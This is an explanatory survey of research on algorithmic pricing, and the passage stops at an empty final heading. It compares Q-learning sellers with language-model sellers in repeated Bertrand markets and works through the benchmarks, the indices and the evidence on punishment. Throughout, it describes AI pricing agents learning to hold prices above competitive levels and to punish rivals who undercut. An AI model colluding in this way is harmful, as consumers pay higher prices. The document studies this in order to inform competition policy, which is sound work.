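# Supracompetitive pricing without communication: Q-learning sellers, language-model sellers, and how far one predicts the other

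## The pricing game and its benchmarks

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set and revise a firm's prices. Hotels and airlines have done this for decades, and sellers on online marketplaces now do it routinely. Competition authorities worry that if two rival firms each use a pricing program that learns from experience, the programs might end up keeping prices high without being told to and without exchanging messages.

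Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs called Q-learners price against each other, and the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT) into the same market, and they also priced above the competitive level. The Q-learning result is a guide to how LLM agents price only if whatever raised the Q-learners' prices is also present in LLM agents.

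A Q-learner keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation, and after every period it updates one entry using the profit it just earned. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest estimate. An LLM agent instead sends a language model a text prompt each period, with a goal, such as maximising long-run profit, and a record of the market so far. It then posts the price that the model returns.

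### The repeated Bertrand game

Both kinds of program play a repeated Bertrand game, in which firms compete by choosing prices. In each period, all the firms set their prices at the same time, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit. The same firms and customers return in the next period. In the usual version, every firm can see what its rivals charged before.

The game has two benchmark prices. The Nash price, the competitive benchmark, is the price at which no firm could earn more this period by changing its own price alone. Firms that ignore future profits should end up charging it. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit, as if one owner controlled them all. At the Nash price, all the firms would earn more if they all charged more, but a firm that raises its price alone earns less. At the monopoly price, each firm could earn more this period by undercutting the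 others.

If the market opened only once, the analysis would end there. Repetition changes the firms' incentives because a firm that undercuts its rivals today faces them again tomorrow, after they have seen its price.

### What counts as collusion

Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Collusion is a narrower idea and can be explicit or tacit. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) illustrates explicit collusion with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern and discuss raising their prices together. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate on higher prices without any explicit agreement. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for pricing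 software, where explicit collusion can run through a side channel and tacit collusion uses only information that the market makes public.

Prices can be supracompetitive without collusion. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) gives the example of firms that persuade the government to impose a price floor above the competitive level. Their prices are then supracompetitive, but the firms have no collusive arrangement with one another. A firm can also charge too much on its own, though it will normally lose money by doing so. The question is why a firm would want to keep its price high when it could profitably undercut its rivals.

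Harrington's answer is that what a firm does today affects what its rivals do tomorrow. In the wording that Calvano and colleagues quote, collusion involves "a reward-punishment scheme designed to provide the incentives" for firms to keep pricing above the competitive level. The simplest such scheme is called grim trigger. Each firm starts at a high price and stays there as long as every other firm does. Once any firm undercuts, all of them charge the competitive price from then on. If every firm follows this rule, an observer sees only high prices and never a punishment, because the threat of punishment deters undercutting.

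Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces. The penalty must outweigh the gain from cheating, and carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest, or nobody would believe the threat. He adds that adopting such a strategy makes sense for a firm only if it expects the others to have adopted it too.

Researchers who study LLM agents often use looser language. Fish and colleagues apply the term "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that elevated prices harm consumers whatever process produced them. They judge their experiments by whether prices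 converge and how far above the Nash price they end up.

This last argument is hard to fault from the customer's point of view, but it is much less satisfactory for forecasting. A high price can survive a seller's search for a more profitable price if rivals would punish a cut, but if the sellers have merely failed to notice that undercutting is profitable, the high price lasts only until one of them notices. Calvano and colleagues make the related point that firms would probably soon drop a program that failed badly at maximising profit, so high prices that come from such failures are a smaller worry for competition policy.

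### Logit demand and the two-firm market

A simulation needs a rule for how customers react to prices. Almost all the work on both kinds of seller uses logit demand, a formula in which cheaper products attract more customers but the cheapest one does not attract them all. With *n* firms, the share of customers who buy from firm *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

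and the firm's profit is its share multiplied by its margin, $(p_i - c_i)\,q_i$. Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a_i$ the quality of its product and $c_i$ the cost of making one more unit. The parameter $\mu$ measures differentiation, meaning how far customers regard the products as imperfect substitutes. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, customers care about nothing but quality and price. The last term, with $a_0$, stands for the outside option of buying nothing.

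The standard parameters, which Calvano and colleagues introduced and later studies copied, are a quality of 2 for every firm, an outside option of 0, differentiation of 0.25 and a marginal cost of 1. An outside option of 0 still lets customers buy nothing. It adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, so some customers always choose not to buy, and more do so as prices rise. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that this keeps joint profit bounded and makes the monopoly price finite. If customers had to buy from one of the firms, two firms acting as one could raise their prices without limit.

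With two firms the benchmarks take only a little calculus. A firm that raises its price a little earns more on each customer it keeps and loses some customers. The two effects balance when

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - q}$$

where *q* is the firm's own share. When both firms satisfy this condition at once, the price is 1.473. Each firm then serves 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223 per period.

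For a single owner of both products, the condition is the same except that the share of customers who buy nothing, $q_0$, replaces $1 - q$. This is because an owner of both products loses only the customers who leave the market, while a separate firm also loses those who switch to its rival. The solution is a price of 1.925 (papers print 1.92 or 1.93), with a profit of 0.337 per firm. The monopoly price is therefore 31 percent above the Nash price, and the profit about 51 percent higher.

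Now suppose that one firm charges 1.925 and the other maximizes its current-period profit. With the rival's price fixed, the first condition gives a price of 1.662. The undercutter's share rises from 36 to 62 percent and its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. The profit of the firm that held its price falls to 0.201, less than it would have earned at the Nash price.

This market is drastically simplified. Calvano and colleagues defend it by pointing out that economists have fitted logit demand to many real industries. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defends it differently, arguing that if collusion did not arise in so simple a setting, it might be even less likely where demand and supply fluctuate. That would make a failure to find collusion in the simple market informative, but it does not show that collusion found there would also arise in other markets.

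### How much the future has to matter

Undercutting brings a one-off gain and, under grim trigger, a loss in every later period. Which is larger depends on the discount factor, $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A seller that holds the monopoly price for ever collects a stream worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$. A seller that undercuts collects the deviation profit $\pi^D$ once and the Nash profit $\pi^N$ from then on, which is worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Holding the price is at least as good when

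$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N} = \frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2229} \approx 0.39$$

This threshold is the critical discount factor. Calvano and colleagues put it at "about 40 percent" for the same market.

The threshold depends on which prices a cheating seller can choose. Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula in a model where sellers can choose only the collusive price or the Nash price, so a cheater must drop to the Nash price. In the logit market, that restriction lowers the deviation profit from 0.412 to 0.368 and the threshold to about 0.21. The higher threshold is more appropriate here because a seller can undercut at 1.66.

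Experiments usually set the discount factor at 0.95, well above the minimum needed to sustain the monopoly price. At 0.95, a firm earns a discounted total of 6.75 if both firms keep charging the monopoly price, and 4.65 if it undercuts and both then charge the Nash price forever. Even one period of punishment is enough to deter undercutting. If both firms charged the Nash price for one period after a cut and then returned to 1.925, the firm that cut its price would gain 0.074 in the period of the cut and lose 0.115 in the next, or 0.109 after discounting.

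A Q-learner's discount factor is a number in its program that enters every update to its table. An LLM agent is instead told in its prompt to be patient, an instruction it may follow closely, loosely or hardly at all. Keppo and colleagues write a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 into the prompt, while Fish and colleagues, in their main experiment, ask for profit "in the long run" and give no number. Comparing 0.95 with 0.39 therefore shows that a patient seller would have good reason to keep the price up, but not that a given LLM agent is such a seller.

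A price cut that follows a rival's price cut is weak evidence of a reward-punishment scheme, because ordinary short-sighted competition also produces one. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66 and its rival expects it to stay there, a rival that cares only about its current profit would also cut. By the same arithmetic, its best price would be about 1.55, which is below the first firm's price. Punishment in the strict sense is a response that goes beyond what would maximise the rival's own current profit.

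### The price index and the profit index

Raw prices mean little to anyone who does not have the benchmarks in mind, so most studies rescale them. The price index is

$$\frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price and $p^N$ and $p^M$ are the Nash and monopoly prices. The profit index has the same form with profits in place of prices. Both are 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues report mainly the profit version, which they call the average profit gain.

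The two indices are equal at 0 and at 1 but generally differ at other values. The values below are for two firms that both charge the price in the first column.

| Common price | Profit per firm | Customers who buy nothing | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.646 | 0.288 | 11% | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 13% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 27% | 1 | 1 |
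| 2.10 | 0.315 | 43% | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 2.35 | 0.223 | 67% | 1.94 | 0.00 |

Below the monopoly price, the profit index is the larger of the two, because profit rises steeply at first and flattens near the monopoly price. The second row uses the average price of 1.6461 that sellers in this market reached in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023). This price is 12 percent above the Nash price, or 38 percent of the way from Nash to monopoly. If two firms both held it, their profit index would be 0.57. A reader who sees 12, 38 and 57 percent in three different papers could easily mistake them for three different degrees of collusion.

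Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. Two firms that both charge 2.35 earn only what they would at the Nash price, because they have lost two thirds of their customers. Their profit index is zero, as it would be under competition, but their remaining customers pay 60 percent more. This matters little for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, whose menu of prices stops just above the monopoly level, but LLM agents do set prices in this range. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers that all used the same small GPT model, and found an average price index of 1.78 and an average profit index of −0.15. Prices had drifted far above the monopoly level in fourteen of the twenty runs, yet the profit index alone would suggest fierce competition.

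Pricing slightly above the monopoly level reduces sellers' profits very little, because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. Fish and colleagues can therefore report profits close to the maximum even though prices sometimes exceed the monopoly level.

### Identical products

In the logit market, even competitive firms earn a margin of 47 percent of cost, because some customers prefer one product to the other. With homogeneous goods, which customers regard as identical, the cheapest seller takes every sale, and sellers who tie for cheapest split the sales. A seller can then gain by slightly undercutting any rival price above cost, so the Nash price falls to marginal cost and profit falls to zero. If sellers must choose from a grid of prices, the Nash price is a step or so above cost, because undercutting that price gains nothing.

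Identical products make cheating more tempting and punishment more severe. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes a market in which total demand is 1 minus the price and production costs nothing. Two sellers at the monopoly price of 0.5 earn 0.125 each. A seller that undercuts the other by the smallest possible amount takes the whole market and earns almost 0.25. With a Nash profit of zero, the critical discount factor is (0.25 − 0.125)/0.25, or one half. That is higher than the 0.39 of the logit market but far below 0.95, so in theory patient sellers of identical goods can also hold the monopoly price.

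### What can be sustained and what is reached

Repeated-game theory shows which prices patient sellers can sustain, but it does not predict that they will end up at the monopoly price or any other. Bichler and colleagues call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Lower target prices have lower critical discount factors. To hold a price of 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, sellers in the logit market need a discount factor of only about 0.17. At 0.95 they can sustain the monopoly price, the halfway price and everything in between. They can also charge the Nash price for ever, which is an equilibrium at any discount factor. Results showing that sufficiently patient players can support a huge range of outcomes are known as folk theorems.

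Patient sellers could sustain a range of outcomes, and which one they reach depends on how they learn. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms with each other and with themselves in a market with identical products, and ran each of the 28 pairings for ten million periods. One algorithm, UCB, favours prices it has seldom tried. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive region, but two UCB sellers facing each other stayed near the top of the permitted range, at a price index of 0.93. The market and the set of sustainable outcomes were the same in every pairing.

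An algorithm that takes future profit into account can still end up pricing competitively. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another of the seven, is a reinforcement-learning method that maximises cumulative reward, as Q-learning does, but it moved to the competitive region in five of its seven pairings. In theory, tacit collusion requires sellers to take future profit into account, but a program can be designed to maximise that profit and still never find a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes low ones.

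This makes it less safe to infer the behavior of LLM agents from that of Q-learners than the shared market suggests. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of markets and finds its strategy by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of periods. An LLM agent starts with what its model learned in training, which, as Keppo and colleagues note, includes textbook accounts of competition among a few firms. The runs of Fish and colleagues lasted 300 periods. The two kinds of agent could reach the same price in different ways. LLM agents also differ from one another. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high, while agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods fell to the lowest prices on the grid.

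## Running Q-learning sellers

Each Q-learner that Calvano and colleagues built consists of a table of numbers, a rule for updating the table and a rule for picking a price from it. None of these parts contains any reference to collusion or the rival's profit.

### The table

A table needs a finite list of prices, so each seller chooses among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The list extends below the Nash price of 1.473 and above the monopoly price of 1.925 by a tenth of the distance between the two. Neither benchmark is on the list, but 1.47 and 1.93 are.

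A seller's price can depend on the state, which is the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period. With 15 prices each, there are 225 states. The table has a row for every state and a column for every price, or 3,375 entries. The entry $Q(s,p)$ is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price *p* in state *s* and choosing the best available price in every later period.

Calvano and colleagues start each seller's table with the profits the seller would earn at each price if its rival priced at random forever, so all the rows start out identical. With the standard parameters, the highest starting entry is 6.278, for a price of 1.58. The entry for 1.62 is 6.244, and the entry for 1.78 is only 5.59.

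### One update by hand

After each period, a seller changes the one entry that it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the seller just earned, $s'$ is the new state and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The term in brackets is a new estimate, equal to this period's profit plus the discounted value of the highest entry in the row for the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

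Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period, and one of them now tries 1.62 while the other stays put. The seller that cut earns 0.354, where staying at 1.78 would have earned it 0.322. The new state is the pair (1.62, 1.78). If the seller has never updated that row, its best entry is still 6.278. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, the new entry is

$$0.85 \times 6.244 + 0.15 \times (0.354 + 0.95 \times 6.278) = 6.255$$

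The value of a cut to 1.62 has risen by 0.011, and the other 3,374 entries are unchanged.

The cut can also be unattractive under the same equation. Suppose that, much later, both sellers have settled at 1.78. Staying there is worth 0.322 per period, or 6.45 in total. Cutting to 1.62 still brings in an extra 0.031 immediately, so it looks better than staying only if the best entry in the row for (1.62, 1.78) is above 6.41. If the rival has come to respond to such cuts by lowering its own price for a few periods, that entry will fall below 6.41 and the seller will hold its price. A fall of only about half a percent is enough. A threat of retaliation can therefore deter a Q-learner that has no representation of its rival's strategy, because retaliation lowers the value in the table for cutting the price.

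### Exploration and the stopping rule

A seller that always picked the price with the highest entry would never learn about most other prices. In period *t*, each seller therefore picks a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry in the current row. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the experimenting fades. With $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, the value in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the share of choices made at random is two thirds after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Over a whole session, a seller visits each entry about 20 times on average through random exploration alone.

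A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. If that never happens, the session ends after a billion periods.

### What two sellers end up charging

Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 exploration parameters between 0 and $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. Testing many settings matters because nobody knows which ones a real firm would choose, and a result that appeared only at a few would be easy to dismiss.

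The average profit index was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole grid. Two sellers charging the same price would earn that much at a price between about 1.70 and 1.80, well above the Nash price but below the monopoly price. Nearly all sessions converged, after about 400,000 periods when exploration was brief and several million when it was extensive. At the midpoint of the grid, convergence took 850,000 periods on average, by which time only about one choice in 5,000 was still random.

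In the closely examined experiment, with a learning rate of 0.15, the average profit index was 85 percent. The sessions did not all end in the same way:

| Long-run outcome | Share of sessions | Profit index | Share in which each strategy is a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the same constant price | 28% | 0.87 | 69% |
| Constant but different prices | 37% | 0.86 | 66% |
| Prices alternate in a two-period cycle | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
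| Longer cycles | 12% | 0.79 | 3% |

The last column gives the share of sessions in which neither seller could have gained by switching to another strategy, given the rival's final strategy and the prices the two had reached. This share was 51 percent over all sessions. In the rest, the sellers were usually close to playing the best reply, and the average loss from not playing it was 0.2 percent of discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues take this as evidence that the high prices do not come from a gross failure to maximise profit.

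Calvano and colleagues also tested a discount factor of 0.35, slightly below the critical value for the monopoly price, where high prices should be hard to sustain. The profit index fell to 16 percent. Even that overstates the sellers' success, because two sellers charging the first grid price above Nash would already score 12 percent. Contrary to theory, the index rose slightly at still lower discount factors. Their explanation is that the discount factor also affects how fast new profits displace old information in the table.

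Other researchers have reproduced the high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each and found an average price index of 0.67. If both sellers charged the same price, that would correspond to a profit index of about 0.87.

### Forcing a price cut

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained sellers and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. They set the price that would earn that seller the most in that period, given what the rival was charging. The rival followed its learned strategy throughout, and the seller that had cut its price returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

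The most common shared price was 1.78, and the online appendix by Calvano and colleagues gives the responses to every possible cut from it. After a cut to 1.62, the rival lowered its price by an average of 13 percent in the next period, to roughly 1.54. The seller that had cut lowered its price by a further 4 percent, to about 1.56. Both prices then climbed back, and the episode lasted just under six periods on average. The seller that cut lost about 3 percent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in 97 percent of these sessions.

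The article reports that, across all the shared starting prices and sizes of cut, a seller that undercut once would have done better to leave its price alone in more than 95 percent of cases. The figure is 93.6 percent in an online appendix summary that also covers sessions with unequal or cycling prices.

It is less clear whether the rival's response is punishment in the strict sense, because a short-sighted rival that expected the other seller to stay at 1.62 would also charge about 1.54. Small cuts are more informative. When the forced cut was only from 1.78 to 1.74, the short-sighted response would have been about 1.59, but both the rival and the seller that had cut dropped to roughly 1.54. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting, and they argue that a system that merely drifted back to its resting point after a disturbance would be unlikely to do it. The rival's response hardly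 depends on the size of the cut, so after a very deep cut to 1.43, its price of 1.54 is milder than the short-sighted response, which would be about 1.45.

In their sessions, Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, where sellers respond to an undercut with permanently low prices. This is because while sellers are still exploring random prices, one of them will eventually undercut the other by chance. A pair playing grim trigger would then be stuck at low prices until further random choices happened to raise both. Strategies that return to high prices after a few periods survive these undercuts.

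Rivals responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices everywhere on the grid of learning and exploration rates, and settings with harsher responses tended to have higher profits (correlation 0.76). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same sequence in their own pairs. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, both prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent. However, they dispute that any of this amounts to a punishment mechanism.

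### Taking turns and changing demand

Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers simultaneous price-setting unrealistic for pricing software and has the sellers take turns. They sell identical products, and each responds only to its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, the table has just 49 entries.

Out of 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods, 667 ended with above-competitive profits and strategies that were best replies to each other. In 241 of those, the sellers reached the monopoly price. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in each of these runs. Prices kept falling for a few periods before returning to the monopoly level, and the seller that had cut lost money overall. In each run, the price jumped back up all at once, but the jumps came at different times, so the average price across runs recovers gradually, as it does in the simultaneous market.

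When the sellers had more prices to choose from, 25 in all, almost no runs ended in mutual best replies. The sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped to a high price and the undercutting began again. The same seller made this costly jump every time, and the other benefited. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark, but a seller in such a cycle could have earned more with a different strategy. Q-learning therefore produces high prices more easily than it produces a stable collusive equilibrium.

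Fluctuating demand creates another difficulty, because undercutting is most tempting when there are many customers to win. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) lets two Q-learners see whether demand is high or low before setting prices. The products are again identical. Demand changes at random from period to period, and the monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. The state now includes current demand and last period's demand as well as last period's prices. Learning took an average of 2.68 million periods.

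At a discount factor of 0.96, the sellers usually charged more when demand was high. In the 79 percent of sessions that followed this pattern, prices averaged 2.14 in low demand and 3.13 in high demand, and each seller earned 72 percent of its share of the monopoly profit. At 0.66 the most common pattern was the reverse, with prices averaging 1.44 in low demand and 0.77 in high demand, and each seller earned only 33 percent of its share. Ye sees a qualitative match with Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 theory, in which less patient firms have to hold prices down during booms to remove the temptation to undercut. The match is loose, because in theory a discount factor of 0.66 is high enough to sustain the monopoly price in both demand states, and the Q-learners fell well short of that.

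Ye's sellers were also less well protected against undercutting. When Ye forced the most profitable price cut available at a discount factor of 0.96, it was unprofitable only about half the time at most exploration rates. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues let an outside firm enter and leave the market at random, more than half of the forced cuts were profitable. The profit index fell to just under 60 percent, which is still high. Random demand that the sellers could not observe lowered the index less, from 85 to 80 percent with moderate shocks and to 70 percent with the largest ones. Supracompetitive profits thus appear in a fairly wide range of simulated markets, but the finding that undercutting is almost never profitable holds mainly in the simple, unchanging one.

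### Why two learners may never settle

A single Q-learner's table provably converges to the true values, and its choices become optimal, if it keeps trying every price in every state and its learning rate and exploration meet certain conditions. The proof also requires a stable environment, in which the same price in the same state always leads to the same distribution of profits and next states.

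A second learner breaks this condition. In the worked example, the value of cutting from 1.78 to 1.62 depends on what the rival does next. Early on, the rival prices mostly at random, and the cut looks attractive. Later, the rival may respond with its own cut, which makes the old entry wrong. When the first seller changes its price in turn, the rival's entries also become out of date. Klein describes this as a moving-target problem, since each seller's best response shifts whenever the other's strategy does. The two could in principle keep adjusting to each other indefinitely, or settle on strategies that are not best replies, so researchers run thousands of sessions and check the outcome afterwards.

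Reducing exploration over time makes the sellers much more likely to settle, because each seller's rival becomes more predictable as it makes fewer random choices. It also slows learning. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that visiting all 3,375 entries 20 times each would take only 67,500 periods if the sellers priced purely at random. But a seller cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival does not respond to anything. The sellers must choose their preferred prices for long enough to learn how each responds to the other, which raises the total towards a million periods.

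### The time that learning takes

How long a million periods lasts depends on how often prices change. Frick notes that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, the 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the grid would take 97 years. More frequent price changes would shorten that time, but each period has to be long enough for customers to react and for the seller to see its profit.

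The discount factor makes the problem worse. At 0.95, profit 100 periods from now is worth 0.6 percent of the same profit today, so a firm that discounts at this rate would place almost no value on higher prices that arrive after hundreds of thousands of periods. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, therefore concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

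Some algorithms learn faster. Frick replaces the table with neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. Pairs of these sellers could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly pricing. But they did so less reliably, and their learned responses made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of simulations.

A firm could also train its software in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training carries over, Calvano and colleagues paired sellers that had finished learning with new rivals. The profit index dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what a seller had learned was specific to its old rival. The new pairs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that can still be tens of thousands of periods in a live market.

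Calvano and colleagues say that the time scale of learning "remains an open issue". They describe their study as a proof of concept that concentrates on what the algorithms eventually learn. They deliberately chose a slow method and let the sellers interact for as many periods as they needed, though they point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete.

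## Deciding whether Q-learning sellers collude or learn badly

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learners choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The price in such a market depends on total output, so firms can raise it by producing less. The Q-learners produced less than they would have at the one-period equilibrium, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But Calvano and colleagues point out that some of these learners had no memory of past play and cared only about current profit, and that they held back output even more. A seller without memory cannot punish a rival for cheating, and a seller that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment, so something other than the threat of punishment must have kept their output down.

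The same thing might be happening to patient Q-learners that do have a memory. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuine collusion if a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, and spurious collusion if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more by undercutting. The price index can be the same in both cases, but a better learning algorithm should get rid of spurious collusion and might help sellers reach genuine collusion faster.

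### High prices without any threat

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a market with two sellers of an identical product. The sellers have no costs, and each can charge either 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price. The cheaper seller serves all of it, and the sellers split it equally if their prices match. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If one charges 0.5 and the other charges 2, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. Each seller therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever its rival charges.

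Suppose both sellers are Q-learners with no memory and a discount factor of zero. Each keeps one estimate per price, always charges the price with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate halfway towards the profit it just earned. The starting estimates, 2.0 and 1.9, are higher than any possible profit. This common trick, called optimistic initialization, makes a learner try every price, because each one earns less than its starting estimate.

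| Period | Estimate for 0.5 | Estimate for 2 | Both charge | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.313 | 1.900 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 1.450 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.313 | 1.225 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 1.225 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 1.113 | 2 | 1 |

From then on, the estimate for the high price falls towards 1 but never reaches 0.969, so both sellers charge 2 forever. Either could earn 1.25 by undercutting, but neither learns this because each tried the low price only when the other did too.

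Now suppose that, from period 6, each seller updates both estimates every period. It updates the estimate for the price it did not charge using the profit that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In period 6 both charge 2, and the estimate for 2 falls to 1.056. The estimate for 0.5 moves halfway towards 1.25 and reaches 1.109, so both sellers charge 0.5 in period 7. A price of 2 would have earned nothing against a rival charging 0.5, so its estimate drops to 0.528. The estimate for 0.5 stays higher from then on.

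Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared the two updating rules in a larger market, with 100 possible prices between 0.01 and 10 and a unit cost of 2. Sellers that updated only the price they charged ended up charging well above cost, while sellers that updated every price ended up charging competitive prices. Banchio and Mantegazza explain the second result by proving that sellers learn to charge 2.03 or 2.13, the two equilibrium prices on this grid, if they explore a little and update all their prices at the same rate.

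However, a seller has to know a lot about demand to calculate what an untried price would have earned. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues object that such a seller is no longer learning on its own. They add that Asker and colleagues also programmed their algorithms to expect competitive rivals, which makes collusion harder to learn. They say genuine collusion still emerged where it was feasible.

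### How much exploration is enough

In the worked example, a random price cut can also end the high price. Suppose one seller tries 0.5 at random after both estimates for the high price have settled near 1. It earns 1.25, its rival earns nothing, and within three periods both charge 0.5 permanently. The change is fast because the learning rate is 0.5, so a single result moves an estimate halfway to the new value.

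Sellers that learn more slowly may return to high prices even if they experiment occasionally. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same incentives, in which cooperating corresponds to charging the high price. The learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and chose at random 10 percent of the time. While both cooperate, each learns from occasional experiments that defecting earns more. One eventually switches to defecting, and the other soon follows, because cooperating with a defector earns little. Both then learn that defecting earns less when both do it. They now rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it stay close to what it earned when both cooperated, and they return to it at about the same time.

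Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the estimates of two independent learners rise and fall together. The amount of exploration needed to rule it out depends on the payoffs. In one version, each player earns 3.60 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a player that defects alone earns 3.80. The paper's formula implies that learners starting with identical estimates would have to choose at random about two thirds of the time to be certain to end up defecting.

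Abada and Lambin (2020) also suggested that too little exploration causes the apparently collusive behaviour of algorithms that operate batteries. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) shows that two memoryless Q-learners do not learn to cooperate if they explore at a constant rate forever. If exploration fades too fast, they can wrongly estimate that cooperation earns more and never correct the error. The paper also simulates sellers that choose quantities and remember the previous period, with a final exploration rate of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and finds that sellers that explore more cooperate less.

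That last result is also consistent with genuine collusion, because a rival that often acts at random is harder to deter and to cooperate with. The theoretical result is stronger evidence, because sellers without a memory cannot punish.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers with a one-period memory can also get stuck. In one of their cases, every entry in the table starts at zero. If all the sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, no other price gets a positive estimate, so they keep charging the high price. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The proof relies on this coincidence, so it doesn't show how often sellers get stuck this way.

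Calvano and colleagues tested the exploration argument directly in the 2023 note. Their market had identical products, a unit cost of 1, customers willing to pay up to 2, and 15 possible prices. Memoryless sellers that started with optimistic estimates, like Asker and colleagues' sellers, settled on prices well above cost. When the sellers instead started with neutral estimates and explored at random, they almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

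They then gave the sellers a one-period memory and varied the discount factor. With optimistic initialization, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low discount factors and rose at higher ones, until the sellers earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. A forced price cut led to punishment under random exploration, but not under optimistic initialization when the sellers had no memory or hardly valued the future.

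This is good evidence that some Q-learners genuinely collude. If the sellers had only failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, removing their memory or their patience should not have restored competition. The note suggests that Waltman and Kaymak's learners stopped exploring too soon.

### How often the collusion is genuine

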